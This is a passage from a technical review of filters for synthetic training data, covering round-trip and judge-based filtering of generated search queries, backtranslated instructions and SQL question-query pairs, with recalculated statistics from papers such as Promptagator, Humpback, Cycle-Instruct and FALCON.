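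An existing retriever would avoid memorisation, but it may perform poorly on the collection's subject. *DMRetriever* (2025), a paper on search models for disaster management, rejected the usual top-K filter because open retrieval models were too weak in that field, and used a filter based on mutual agreement instead. Another option is to train the checker on the collection's own synthetic pairs, which at least exposes it to the right vocabulary.

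### What the filter gained and where it hurt

*Promptagator* measures search quality by nDCG@10, which rewards putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. If a query's only relevant document is at rank i, the score is 1/log₂(i + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

The test covered eleven collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search models.

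| Collections | Effect of the filter at K = 1 |
| --- | --- |
| Eight of the eleven | Higher nDCG@10 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | Lower |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | Lower |
| Average over the eleven | 2.5 points higher |

This gain is substantial, since the complete system beat ColBERT v2, a strong search model trained on human data, by a little over 1.2 points on average and would probably have fallen behind without the filter. *Promptagator* plots the changes for individual collections but does not list them as numbers. It also reports the total number of generated queries, 29.23 million for each type of prompt, but not how many the filter removed, so the base rate and recall are unknown.

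NFCorpus and SciFact are the smallest collections, with a few thousand documents each, so they had the fewest generated queries. For these two, the loss of data from filtering probably outweighed the benefit of removing errors, as it did for BERT-Large in the Nvidia experiment. A first retriever trained on so few pairs may also be unreliable for identifying bad queries.

Most of the discarded pairs inspected by hand were bad. Many queries were too general and matched many documents, and others contained invented details unrelated to the source. But some queries were good and had failed only because the retriever ranked another document higher.

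### Good queries with several right answers

The comparison rule itself causes some of these losses, because a good search query often has several right documents. If m documents answer a query equally well and the retriever orders them roughly at random, the source comes first with probability 1/m and appears in the top K with probability K/m (or 1, if K is at least m).

Suppose a set of 1,000 good queries contains 500 narrow ones with one relevant document each and 500 broad ones with five each. With a perfect retriever and K = 1, all of the narrow queries pass but only about 100 of the broad ones do. Broad queries fall from half of the data to about a sixth, even though the retriever ranks a relevant document first every time. Setting K to 5 would keep all the broad queries but would also admit more queries that only loosely fit their source. *Promptagator* suggests choosing K separately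 for each query but leaves this to future work.

A query that copies its source document passes the filter easily. *It's All Relative!* (Chaudhary, Raman and Bendersky, 2023) includes a query generated from a short encyclopedia entry about a drawing by Bruegel. The query is the entry's first sentence turned into a question, including the year, the materials and the artist's nationality. Almost any retriever would find the source, even one that only counts shared words. Nobody who needed to look up the drawing would type that query, and a retriever trained on many like it would learn little about matching different wordings.

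Filters that keep a query only if it retrieves its source document seem to reject human-written queries more often than synthetic ones. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) applied one such filter to queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing searches with matching passages, and to queries that a language model had written for passages from the same collection. Of 200,000 human queries, 56,000 passed, compared with 96,000 to 98,000 synthetic ones. A related paper, *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025), then trained retrievers on 56,000 queries of each kind, matched as closely as possible by passage. Neither kind was clearly better, so the synthetic queries' higher pass rate did not mean that each one was more useful for training. However, the comparison included only queries that had passed, and some of the rejected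 human ones were probably paired with the wrong passage.

Losing broad queries also has a benefit. When a retriever is trained, the loss function treats every other document in the batch as a wrong answer, and many developers add "hard negatives", which are documents that look relevant but supposedly are not. If a query has several right documents, some of these negatives will be right too. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) found many such cases in MS MARCO, including a query about yin and yang for which all the supposed negatives gave a correct definition. Chaudhary and colleagues found the same problem in product search, where a system that retrieved negatives for its generated queries labelled a steel drawer pull as a wrong result for "stainless steel pull". That system scored 61 on nDCG@10, compared with 89 for one that generated its own irrelevant queries. Chaudhary and colleagues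 think the mislabelled negatives probably explain the poor result.

An accurate broad query may therefore still harm training unless the developer also corrects its negatives. A top-1 filter avoids this by discarding the query, but that leaves the retriever with fewer training examples of the broad searches that people often make.

### Having a language model judge relevance

Chaudhary and colleagues used a prompted language model instead of a retriever. They gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, example query-document pairs marked relevant or irrelevant, followed by the generated query and its source document. The model assigned a probability to each label, and the filter kept the query if the more probable label matched the intended one.

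They still call this a round-trip filter, and it is one when the generator receives both a document and a label. The generator writes a query to fit the label, and the checker tries to recover the label. The checker no longer compares the source document with the rest of the collection, so different errors get through. The table shows the expected behavior of each method, not experimental results.

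| Generated query | Top-1 retrieval | Relevance judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About a different subject from its document | Discarded | Discarded |
| Good, but five documents answer it | Usually discarded | Kept |
| "What is this page about?" | Usually discarded | May be kept |
| The document's first sentence as a question | Kept | Kept |
| "Who founded [company]?" for a page that does not say | Kept if the pattern is common in training | Discarded if the model reads closely |

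The published counts give some idea of how the judgements worked in practice. In one experiment PaLM 2 wrote only relevant queries, and in another it wrote equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant queries, each in response to a separate request. The last two columns are calculated from the number of queries kept, and are approximate because the procedure also removed some duplicates.

| Collection | Relevant queries only: share kept | Both kinds: "relevant" queries judged relevant | Both kinds: "irrelevant" queries judged relevant |
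| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 research) | 77% | 74% | 54% |
| Touché (arguments) | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 24% | 22% | 14% |
| FiQA (finance) | 20% | 41% | 37% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 14% | 13% | 8% |

Whether PaLM 2 accepted a query depended more on the collection than on whether the query was meant to be relevant. For FEVER, it rejected most of the queries it had written to be relevant, while for TREC-COVID it accepted over half of those it had written to be irrelevant. The generator may be the cause, because its two kinds of query were sometimes hard to tell apart. For a text about party bosses, it wrote "why are political parties undemocratic" as relevant and "why are political parties bad" as irrelevant. Or the judgements may have been too strict for short encyclopedia entries and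 too lenient for medical abstracts. Chaudhary and colleagues do not report a sample of discarded queries, which would help to separate these explanations. They also did not train on unfiltered queries or compare their filter with top-K retrieval, so their results do not show whether the filter is better than either alternative.

More recently, *RARE* (2026) checked judgements of this kind against human reviewers. It used two language-model filters to remove bad questions from a search benchmark, and eight researchers then reviewed 120 kept and 120 discarded questions for each filter. They judged 93% of the first filter's kept questions and 90% of the second's to be good, but also 42% and 49% of the discarded ones. If half of all questions passed, as in the sample, r/s would be about 6.6 for the first filter and 3.9 for the second, compared with about 2 for the 2019 question-answering filter.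 Recall would be only 69% and 65%. *RARE* accepts this loss of good questions because a flawed test question does more damage than a missing one, which is less true of training data.

The size of the judging model matters as well. *ARHN* (2026) used language models to find mislabelled hard negatives. For each query, an 8-billion-parameter model relabelled an average of 3.1 negatives as relevant and removed another 3.9, while a 32-billion-parameter version relabelled 1.6 and removed 2.2. The smaller models' more aggressive changes could make the training data worse. Larger models also make mistakes. In *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons*, GPT-4o accepted passages about other food magazines for a query that asked which of two named magazines was about food.

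It is also unclear how much filtering today's generated queries need. *DisastIR* (2025), a benchmark for disaster management, asked a language model to write a directly relevant passage for each query, but later labelling showed that some were only partly relevant, which the paper cites as a reason for consistency filtering. *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) generated up to 800,000 queries per setting with open models and skipped the round trip to make differences between those models easier to see. Neither paper trained the same retriever with and without a filter, so the 2022 ablation remains the more direct evidence, even though it used an older generator. No study seems to have compared top-K retrieval with a strong relevance judge on the same synthetic queries.

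## Instruction backtranslation: writing instructions for existing texts

A chat assistant learns to follow requests from pairs of instructions and responses. Writing these pairs by hand is slow, but the web already contains a huge number of texts that could serve as responses, such as recipes, buying guides and explanations of how things work. In instruction backtranslation, a model generates the instruction that each existing text would answer. The work that introduced the name had a language model rate each pair, much as Chaudhary and colleagues did with search queries, and did not try to recover the response from the instruction.

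### From a web page to a training pair

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, started with LLaMA, a Meta language model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They had 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and used only English responses with the best human ranking. They also had 502,133 passages from ClueWeb, a collection of web pages. Each passage was the text under one heading, between 600 and 3,000 characters long. The method has five steps:

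1. Train LLaMA on the seed pairs in reverse, so that it reads a response and writes the instruction.
2. Have this generator write an instruction for every web passage.
3. Train a second copy of LLaMA on the seed pairs in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Keep only the pairs in the top category, and train LLaMA on these and the seed pairs together.
5. Have the improved model rate all the pairs again, select the top category again and train the final model.

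For a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the generator wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For a page advertising sports coaching for people with disabilities, it wrote a request as if from the business's owner, asking what to include in materials for parents.

In the second round of rating, 41,821 pairs (8.3%) received the top score, and 195,043 (39%) scored at least 4. Li and colleagues called the final models Humpback.

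They also added a sentence to each training example to mark whether it came from the seed data or the web, an idea they took from tagged back-translation. In one comparison against a reference model, the tagged version won 66.5% of the time and the untagged version won 60.0%, each with a standard error of about 3 points.

### A rating instead of a reconstruction

The second copy of LLaMA works from instruction to response, so it could have acted as a checker, but Li and colleagues used it only as a judge. If h is the rating, their filter keeps the pair (x, f(x)) if

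h(x, f(x)) ≥ 4.5.

The formula contains no reconstruction g(f(x)), so this is a quality filter and not a round-trip filter, despite the name of the method.

The rating also covers more than how well the instruction matches the passage, so a pair can fail even when the match is exact. According to the prompt, a pair scores 1 if the response is off-topic, contains advertising or navigation text, or reads like a forum post. A helpful and complete response scores only 3 if it looks like an excerpt from a blog. A 5 requires a perfect reply from an AI assistant.

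This broader test suits the data because a web passage may be useless as a response no matter what instruction the generator writes for it. In machine translation, the given side is usually a correct sentence, so the filter mainly has to catch bad translations.

### How much the selection contributed

To test the effect of selection, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasing amounts of data from three sets: all the pairs, those rated at least 4, and those in the top category. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model. The model improved steadily with more top-rated pairs but not with more unselected pairs. Without the seed pairs, adding more unselected data sometimes made the model worse.

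Unfiltered back-translation, by contrast, often improves translation systems. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to both the mixed quality of web text and errors in the generated instructions, but they did not test the two causes separately.

The selected web pairs did not outperform the same number of seed pairs, but combining the two worked much better than using seed pairs alone. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to judge responses to 805 prompts, the 65-billion-parameter Humpback beat text-davinci-003 83.7% of the time. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, beat it 71.8% of the time.

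These win rates measure which answers a judge prefers, and a preferred answer can be wrong. Li and colleagues list a word problem about jogging among the improvements. A runner completes a three-mile course in 20 minutes and again in 25, so the average speed is 8 miles per hour. The model trained on seed pairs answered 4, and the model that also trained on the selected web pairs answered 13.33.

One of the researchers also labelled 250 pairs as high or low quality, rating about 20% as high. The table compares three judges on these pairs. The r/s column gives the ratio of the pass rate for high-quality pairs to the pass rate for low-quality pairs, calculated from the base rate and the precision. The last column gives the win rate of a small model trained on 100 pairs selected by that judge.

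| Judge | Precision | Recall | r/s | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA trained on seed pairs | 44% | 9% | 3.1 | 35.7 ± 3.0 |
| LLaMA after one round of selection | 52% | 44% | 4.3 | 37.7 ± 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 29 | 41.0 ± 3.1 |

The first judge had a recall of only 9% on the good pairs. Its precision is uncertain, because it selected only about ten of the 250 pairs. After one round of selection and training, recall rose to 44%. GPT-4 was far better than the judge before or after training, but using it would have conflicted with the aim of improving a model without help from a stronger one.

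Low recall matters less here than it did for BERT-Large in the Nvidia experiment, where filtering left too few questions. A developer who needs more pairs can usually process more web pages. Precision matters more, but the data helped even though almost half the pairs the improved judge selected were bad. The differences between the three win rates are too small to show that a better judge led to a better model, since each model trained on only 100 pairs.

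The labelled sample may also not represent the full collection. The improved judge selected about 17% of the 250 labelled pairs but 8% of the 502,133 pairs in the full collection, so its precision on the full collection could differ.

### Rewriting the web page

A filter can discard a pair with a badly written response, but it can't improve the response. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite the response. They generated and rated instructions in almost the same way, using Llama 2 70B and pages from Dolma, an open collection of web text. About 13.6% of the pairs scored 5. They then gave each instruction, with its page as a draft response, to Llama-2-70B-chat, a version that Meta had already trained as an assistant. They prompted it to improve the draft, copy text where possible and try not to add facts.

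One page began with a notice that the reader was browsing a tag archive, then congratulated the conductor Bernard Haitink on an award, and only later described the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's 1990 tour. The generated instruction asked when the orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe and whether it made any recordings there. The rewritten response began with the date of the tour and then described the recordings.

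The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval for two sizes of Llama 2, again measured against text-davinci-003.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters, 12,800 pairs | 70 billion parameters, 51,200 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered, original web text | 71.70 | 87.42 |
| Rewritten, no filter | 73.44 | 90.52 |
| Filtered and rewritten | 74.38 | 91.74 |

Rewriting without a filter worked better than filtering without rewriting. Filtering before rewriting added another 0.9 points for the small model and 1.2 for the large one. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.6 points, so these gains could be chance. A filter should help less when the pairs are also rewritten, because rewriting turns some bad pairs into good ones.

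Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered original pages, so the experiment doesn't show how much the filter helped with the original text. The comparison with Humpback is also uneven, because Llama-2-70B-chat was trained on far more human-written examples than the 3,200 seed pairs.

### What rewriting gives up

Rewriting removes the protection of a human-written target. A model has then written both the instruction and the response, so the assistant can learn to repeat the model's mistakes.

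In one example, the page was a single sentence announcing that Apple had completed its purchase of Shazam, a music-recognition app. The instruction asked for a press release. Llama-2-70B-chat wrote a long one with enthusiastic quotes attributed to the heads of both companies. None of the quotes were in the source. The original pair had received the top rating, and the prompt had discouraged new facts. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can introduce false information and suggest checking for it in future work.

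The rewritten text might also contain so little of the web page that a developer could skip the page and have the chat model answer the instruction itself, which is called distillation. Nguyen and colleagues compared the three kinds of response using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter model after training on 25,600 pairs.

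| Response | Similarity to distilled responses | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original web text | 0.034 | 499 | – |
| Rewritten | 0.340 | 468 | 90.22 |
| Distilled | 0.960 | 567 | 87.58 |

The 0.960 comes from comparing two separate samples of distilled responses, which the model writes without a draft. Rewritten responses are much closer to the model's own style than the web pages are, but still clearly different from distilled ones. Training on rewritten responses also produced a better assistant than training on distilled ones, by 2.6 points. Nguyen and colleagues think the variety of information on the web may explain this, and the rewritten responses did contain many more distinct three-word sequences than the distilled ones.

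Later results are less favourable to the original web text. In *AIR*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on one of two chat datasets, UltraChat or Tulu, and trained them further on 10,000 pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | Before further training | Instruction backtranslation | Back-and-forth translation |
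| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B with UltraChat | 8.9 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B with UltraChat | 10.9 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3-8B with Tulu | 5.2 | 1.1 | 9.0 |

These models already wrote like assistants, and training on web pages seems to have undone much of that. Their answers became two to four times as long. The AIR paper does not make clear whether the plain backtranslation data went through a rating filter like Humpback's, which might have removed the worst pages. Still, a human-written target is only an advantage if it resembles what the model should write, which is nearly always true in translation but often not when a web page serves as the reply.

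The AIR results also raise doubts about whether rewriting beats distillation with newer models. For the Tulu version of Llama-3-8B, an early stage of the method scored 18.0, twice as much as back-and-forth translation. The main difference appears to be that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote new responses to the instructions instead of revising web pages, though Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. If that difference explains the gap, web pages may now be most useful as a source of instructions.

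### Cycle-Instruct and its round-trip filter

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cycle-Instruct*, did use reconstruction. Their method also needs no seed pairs. It splits a collection of text into paragraphs and treats every paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer. A model tidies up both kinds. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B then train each other:

1. The answering model writes an answer to each real question.
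2. The questioning model learns to recover the real question from that answer.
3. The questioning model writes a question for each real answer.
4. The answering model learns to recover the real answer from that question.

In steps 2 and 4, the target is the existing text, as in the back-translation experiments with Odia and Swahili. The final dataset combines the pairs from steps 1 and 3. The answers in the step 1 pairs are generated, however, so an assistant trained on them learns from model-written targets.

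The filter is an optional last step. For a real answer a with a generated question f(a), the answering model produces the reconstruction g(f(a)). If φ turns a text into an embedding, the distance is

d = ‖φ(a) − φ(g(f(a)))‖.

For a real question, the two models swap roles. Shen and colleagues then group the given texts by content into about 200 clusters and, from each cluster, drop the 5% of pairs with the largest distances. Filtering within clusters prevents the removal of a whole topic or format that is hard to reconstruct.

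Dropping a fixed 5% of each cluster limits how much the filter can improve the data. If 80% of the pairs are good, that share rises only to 84% (80/95), even when every pair removed is bad. The filter also removes 5% of a cluster whether all of its pairs are good or all are bad.

The table shows results for five sources of text. Scores for the first four are averages over four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), CRASS (reasoning about hypothetical situations) and DROP (reading and arithmetic). The score for the fifth, medical flashcards, is an average over eight medical and scientific subjects from MMLU.

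| Source of the training text | Untrained model | No filter | Round-trip filter | Change from filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-GPT4 (general instructions) | 47.13 | 53.24 | 54.17 | +0.93 |
| Dolly-15k (general instructions) | 47.13 | 51.07 | 51.00 | −0.07 |
| OASST-1 (conversations) | 47.13 | 51.72 | 51.98 | +0.26 |
| WikiHow (how-to articles) | 47.13 | 50.62 | 51.07 | +0.45 |
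| Medical flashcards | 58.9 | 63.0 | 63.6 | +0.6 |

Shen and colleagues write that filtering improved the results on every benchmark, but their tables contradict this. The Dolly average fell slightly, and the Dolly model's MMLU score dropped from 58.96 to 58.26. Scores on two of the eight medical subjects also fell.

The largest gain comes mostly from one small test. For Alpaca-GPT4, the score rose by 2.55 points on CRASS and by an average of 0.39 on the other three benchmarks. CRASS has 274 questions, so the increase amounts to seven more correct answers, which could easily happen by chance.

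Most of the improvement over the untrained model came before any filtering. For Alpaca-GPT4, training on the unfiltered pairs added 6.1 points and the filter added 0.9. A second cycle of unfiltered training raised the score from 53.24 to 54.01, almost as much as filtering did. For Dolly, two more cycles raised the score from 51.07 to 53.13, while filtering had no effect.

Four of the five averages rose, so the filter may have a small benefit. But Shen and colleagues report only one result per setting, with no margin of error, and they did not compare the filter with dropping 5% of the pairs at random. They also don't report reading the discarded pairs, so it is unclear whether those were worse than the pairs they kept. GPT-4o mini had rated the relevance of the unfiltered questions to their answers at 8.8 to 10.0 out of 10 on average, so if those ratings are right, a filter had little to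 remove.

The ratings may be too generous, however. One Dolly answer says that a human has two legs, a horse has four, and so on. The original instruction asked for seven animals to be classified as having two or four legs. A generator trained on seed pairs instead asked for a program that prints an animal's number of legs. After two cycles, Cycle-Instruct produced an instruction to classify words such as "dog" and "run" as nouns or verbs. Shen and colleagues present this as progress because the task is again a classification, but the pair is wrong because the instruction no longer mentions legs.

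### Why the original text rarely comes back

Part of the difficulty is that an instruction can have many good responses. A factual question about a passage usually has one short answer, but good responses to an instruction to list diamond cuts can differ in order, length, detail and wording. Broad search queries have the same problem to a lesser degree. Even a perfect checker would almost never reproduce the original text of several hundred words, so an exact-match filter would discard nearly every pair, good or bad.

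A single response can also fit many instructions. The passage on diamond cuts could answer a student's question, or a request for text for a jeweller's website or a short history of Art Deco rings. When the questioning model in Cycle-Instruct reconstructs a real question from a generated answer, it cannot determine which of the suitable questions was the original.

A looser comparison rule accepts good pairs but also many bad ones. "Write something about diamonds" is a poor instruction for a passage about three particular cuts, but the checker would probably respond with a text whose embedding is fairly close to the original's. Conversely, two excellent replies to the same instruction may have distant embeddings if one is a list and the other an essay. The filter is useful only if bad instructions usually produce texts further from the original than good ones do.

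Reproducing the text exactly is not a desirable goal, because the surest way to achieve it is to copy the whole text into the instruction. A strict filter would also favour long instructions that give away most of the response. In Humpback, the top-rated pairs had shorter instructions, averaging 115 characters compared with 352 across all pairs. This was close to the average of 148 in the human-written seed data.

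The checker also has less information than it did in question answering, because it receives only the instruction and not the passage. If the instruction is about the Chicago Symphony Orchestra's tour, the checker cannot generate the fact that the orchestra recorded Bruckner's Eighth Symphony in Leningrad on 22 November unless it has already learned it. A round-trip filter would therefore tend to discard responses containing facts that are new to the checker, which are one of the main reasons to use web text.

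Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer the backtranslated instructions without seeing the web pages, as a checker would. The MAUVE similarity between these distilled responses and the original pages was only 0.034. MAUVE compares whole collections, not individual pairs, and much of the gap is probably style. An embedding filter might still rank the pairs in a useful order, but its threshold would have to allow for a large difference in style even when the instruction is good.

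*HSS-Synth* (2026), which generates training data for the humanities and social sciences, uses a comparison rule designed for this problem. A model answers the generated instruction, and a second step compares the answer with the source document. The pair passes only if the answer and the document agree on the core content and key points, and the instruction covers the essential information without explicitly referring to the document. Wording and structure may differ. But the answering model must know the key points or get them from the instruction, so the rule may favour familiar subjects or very detailed instructions.

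Another option is to avoid writing a reconstruction and calculate how much the instruction i raises the probability of the original response x:

log p(x | i) − log p(x).

This resembles the comparison *ScIRGen* made with and without a source document. It does not penalise a good instruction for having many possible responses, because the model never has to choose one. But an instruction that contains the whole response would get an excellent score, so a developer would still need to limit copying.

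### Complex instructions built from the difference

When the model's answer to an instruction differs from the original document, Liu and colleagues treat the difference as a sign that the instruction leaves something out. They wanted to create instructions with several requirements, such as a particular format, tone or audience. Models often fail to follow such instructions completely.

A larger guide model writes a simple instruction for a document, rewrites the document as a reply and rates the instruction. If the instruction scores at least 4 out of 5, the model in training answers it. The guide compares this answer with the rewritten document and adds to the instruction one requirement that the document meets and the answer does not. This process repeats up to five times. Finally, the guide writes a new response to the complete instruction, so the document never becomes a training target.

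Liu and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps a requirement only if the model still fails to meet it when the instruction includes it. This is almost the reverse of a round-trip filter, which keeps the pairs that the checker gets right. The table shows results for two versions of Llama-3-8B, one previously trained on UltraChat and the other on Tulu. The FollowBench score is the percentage of instructions for which the model met every requirement.

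| How the guide chose the requirements | FollowBench, UltraChat / Tulu | AlpacaEval 2, UltraChat / Tulu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 41.0 / 34.9 | 8.9 / 5.2 |
| Without comparing answers | 47.2 / 47.6 | 19.1 / 18.3 |
| By comparing with the guide's own answer | 51.2 / 50.6 | 20.0 / 17.0 |
| By comparing with the rewritten document | 52.3 / 54.2 | 19.7 / 20.5 |
| The same, then filtering out requirements the model could meet | 50.7 / 51.4 | 21.0 / 21.1 |

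Comparing answers added 3 to 7 points on FollowBench, the largest gain after the one from initial training. Using the document as the reference instead of the guide's own answer raised scores by 1.1 points in one case and 3.5 in the other. The filter lowered FollowBench scores by 1.7 and 2.8 points but raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 1.3 and 0.6. Liu and colleagues attribute the FollowBench loss to instructions having fewer requirements. Most of the benefit came early. The Tulu model's FollowBench score rose from 46.4 with the initial instructions to 53.8 after two rounds, then hardly changed.

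*RECAST* (2025) also builds instructions with many requirements, but filters them in the opposite way. GPT-4o checks each requirement against the existing response and removes those that the response does not meet, which left 355,751 requirements. Human experts who reviewed the removed requirements agreed 90.1% of the time that the response had broken them, which suggests that about a tenth of the removals were mistakes. The review did not measure how many broken requirements stayed in the data, so r/s is unknown. Still, checking one requirement at a time is easier than deciding whether two long texts are equivalent, and it does not depend on how many other responses were possible.

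For less common languages, it is hard even to choose a checker. *LuxInstruct* (2025) pairs existing Luxembourgish text with English instructions written by GPT-4.1 mini. The model has to understand Luxembourgish but not write it, and the filters are simple rules, such as discarding a response that is not in Luxembourgish. A round-trip filter would need a checker that writes good Luxembourgish from an English instruction, which is the skill the dataset is meant to teach.

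## Database queries and program code rebuilt from their descriptions

A model can rarely rebuild a web page from its instruction because many different texts would answer the instruction equally well. Programs have a similar problem, since two programmers with the same task will write different code, but a developer can run both programs and compare what they do. In this version of the round trip, a model describes a program and a checker writes a new program from the description. The original program and its description pass the filter if the two programs behave alike.

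### Comparing results instead of text

Lee and colleagues, who built the FALCON system for generating database questions and queries, explain it with a small table of Australian licence plates.

| State or territory | Text/background colour |
| --- | --- |
| Australian Capital Territory | blue/white |
| New South Wales | black/yellow |
| New South Wales | black/white |
| Northern Territory | ochre/white |

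A query in SQL, the usual language for databases, selects the states whose colour entry is exactly "black/white" and returns New South Wales. To make a training pair, a model writes a question that the query answers, and the checker turns the question back into SQL. The next table shows three possible outcomes, assuming the comparison ignores repeated rows. The question about black and white and its two readings come from Lee and colleagues. The question about black lettering is a mistake invented for illustration.

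| Generated question | What the rebuilt query looks for | Result | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Which states use black and white as their license plate colors?" | Entries with both colours | New South Wales | Kept |
| The same question | Entries with either colour | All three | Discarded |
| "Which states have black lettering on their plates?" | Entries that begin with "black" | New South Wales | Kept |

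An exact-match rule would reject every row, because none of the rebuilt queries repeats the original condition. Comparing the queries' results instead keeps the reasonable question if the checker looks for both colours, but discards it if the checker looks for either. The question about black lettering is wrong, but it passes because New South Wales is the only state in the table with black letters. Running both queries on a second table where another state also has black letters would expose the mistake.

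Results can also differ in harmless ways. For the question of which player scored the most goals, one query may return only the name, while another also returns the number of goals. Lee and colleagues count the extra column as acceptable, but the two results would fail a strict comparison.

Ordinary program code usually has no stored table to search, so developers compare behaviour with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Such tests miss some faults. In *PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 112 of the 164 HumanEval problems (68.3%) under the original tests, but 13 of those 112 programs failed an extended set of tests, leaving 99 solved (60.4%).

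The tests in real projects can have larger gaps. Allamanis and colleagues sampled passages of code that the tests in open-source Python projects execute, and found that about 40% could each be deleted without changing the test results. Even an empty reconstruction of such a passage would pass, so passing is no evidence that the description is accurate. The researchers removed these passages from their experiment, and a developer building a filter could do the same.

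### FALCON's comparison with human labels

FALCON offers the most direct test of these filters, because Lee and colleagues applied four of them to 181 question-query pairs that people had already judged. In about 84% of the pairs, the question matched the query.

FALCON generates a query first, then questions based on it. A model reads the structure of a database and writes a query, with up to three attempts to produce one that runs. It then writes four questions for the query, and a model prompted as a judge selects the best.

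Two of the four filters make a round trip, in which a model tries to reconstruct the query from the question. In one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gets three attempts. The other follows a method that *Source2Synth* introduced (Lupidi, Gemmell and colleagues, 2024). It trains Qwen-2.5-3B, the small model that generated the data, on the unfiltered pairs and then gives it three attempts.

The remaining two filters check the question against the query directly, without regenerating either. One prompts a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether they match. The other is a small scoring model that Lee and colleagues trained for this purpose.

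Lee and colleagues report percentages, all of which are consistent with a set of 153 good pairs and 28 bad ones. For example, the Llama checker's recall of 9.80% is 15 out of 153. The counts, precision and r/s below come from these inferred totals, where r/s is again the pass rate of good pairs divided by that of bad ones.

| Filter | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Precision | r/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
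| None | 153 | 28 | 84.5% | 1 |
| Llama 70B as checker | 15 | 2 | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| Source2Synth method | 6 | 0 | 100% | undefined |
| Llama 70B as judge | 146 | 20 | 88.0% | 1.3 |
| Trained scorer | 142 | 8 | 94.7% | 3.2 |

The Llama checker kept 17 pairs, 15 of them good, and discarded 138 good pairs and 26 bad ones. Choosing 17 pairs at random would yield 14.4 good ones on average, so this result is no evidence that the filter works. The Source2Synth method kept six pairs, all of them good, but six pairs chosen at random would all be good about 36% of the time.

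A Llama model of the same size, used as a judge, matched the checker's precision and kept almost ten times as many good pairs, but it removed only 8 of the 28 bad ones. Its F1, which combines precision and recall, was 91.5%, slightly below the 91.6% from keeping every pair. When most pairs are already good, a filter can have a high F1 without being useful.

The trained scorer did much better, removing 20 bad pairs and only 11 good ones. Lee and colleagues write that it reduced the share of misaligned pairs from 16% to 4%. However, 8 of the 150 remaining pairs were still misaligned, which is 5.3%. The 4% figure fits only if the total includes the discarded pairs, since 8 out of 181 is 4.4%.

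### How the scorer learned to recognise a mismatch

Lee and colleagues made more than 9,000 labelled examples for the scorer from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs each query with a human-written question. A model wrote a new question for each query, and they deliberately damaged half of the examples, for instance by changing a condition. They then scored each generated question against the human one.

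Sentence similarity contributes 40% of the score. The other 60% depends on whether the question names the right tables, columns and values, and each missing or wrong item multiplies this part by 0.7. Every deliberate change also takes 10% off the total.

In one example, the human question asks who gave the worst rating to the film *Love Will Tear Us Apart*, and the generated question asks who gave *The Matrix* a score of 1. Their sentence similarity is 0.67. The generated question leaves out the right film and names a wrong one, so the second part is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The final score is

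(0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.49) × 0.9 = 0.51.

The scoring model learned to predict these values for a question and its query. Lee and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.6, which would exclude a pair with this score. On 101 other examples, the computed scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings.

The scorer's advantage comes partly from training on thousands of examples built on human questions, whereas a round trip needs no labels. A developer in a field without a benchmark like BIRD couldn't train the same scorer.

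### Why the result does not settle the matter

Lee and colleagues compared their scorer with alternatives they had set up themselves, and reported each method at its best threshold. If they chose the thresholds on the same 181 pairs, the results are somewhat optimistic. The scorer passed 8 of only 28 bad pairs, or 29%, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 47%.

More seriously, the paper never explains how it decided whether a regenerated query matched the original. The low recall would make sense if the rule required an exact match. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on FALCON data, its queries for new FALCON questions matched the expected text only 13.8% of the time, although their results overlapped with the expected results by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 70-billion-parameter checker had to reproduce the exact text, the experiment provides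 little evidence about a filter that runs both queries and compares their results.

Ambiguity would cause some losses even with a better rule. One FALCON question asks for patients "who had procedures costing more than $5,000". This could mean that a single procedure cost more than $5,000 or that a patient's procedures cost more than that in total. FALCON accepts both readings and can write a query for each, but a checker that uses only one may return the wrong patients for the other.

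Lee and colleagues also didn't train models on each filter's output, so their comparison shows only which filter agreed best with human judges on these pairs, not which would produce the best model.

### Source2Synth as Lupidi and colleagues designed it

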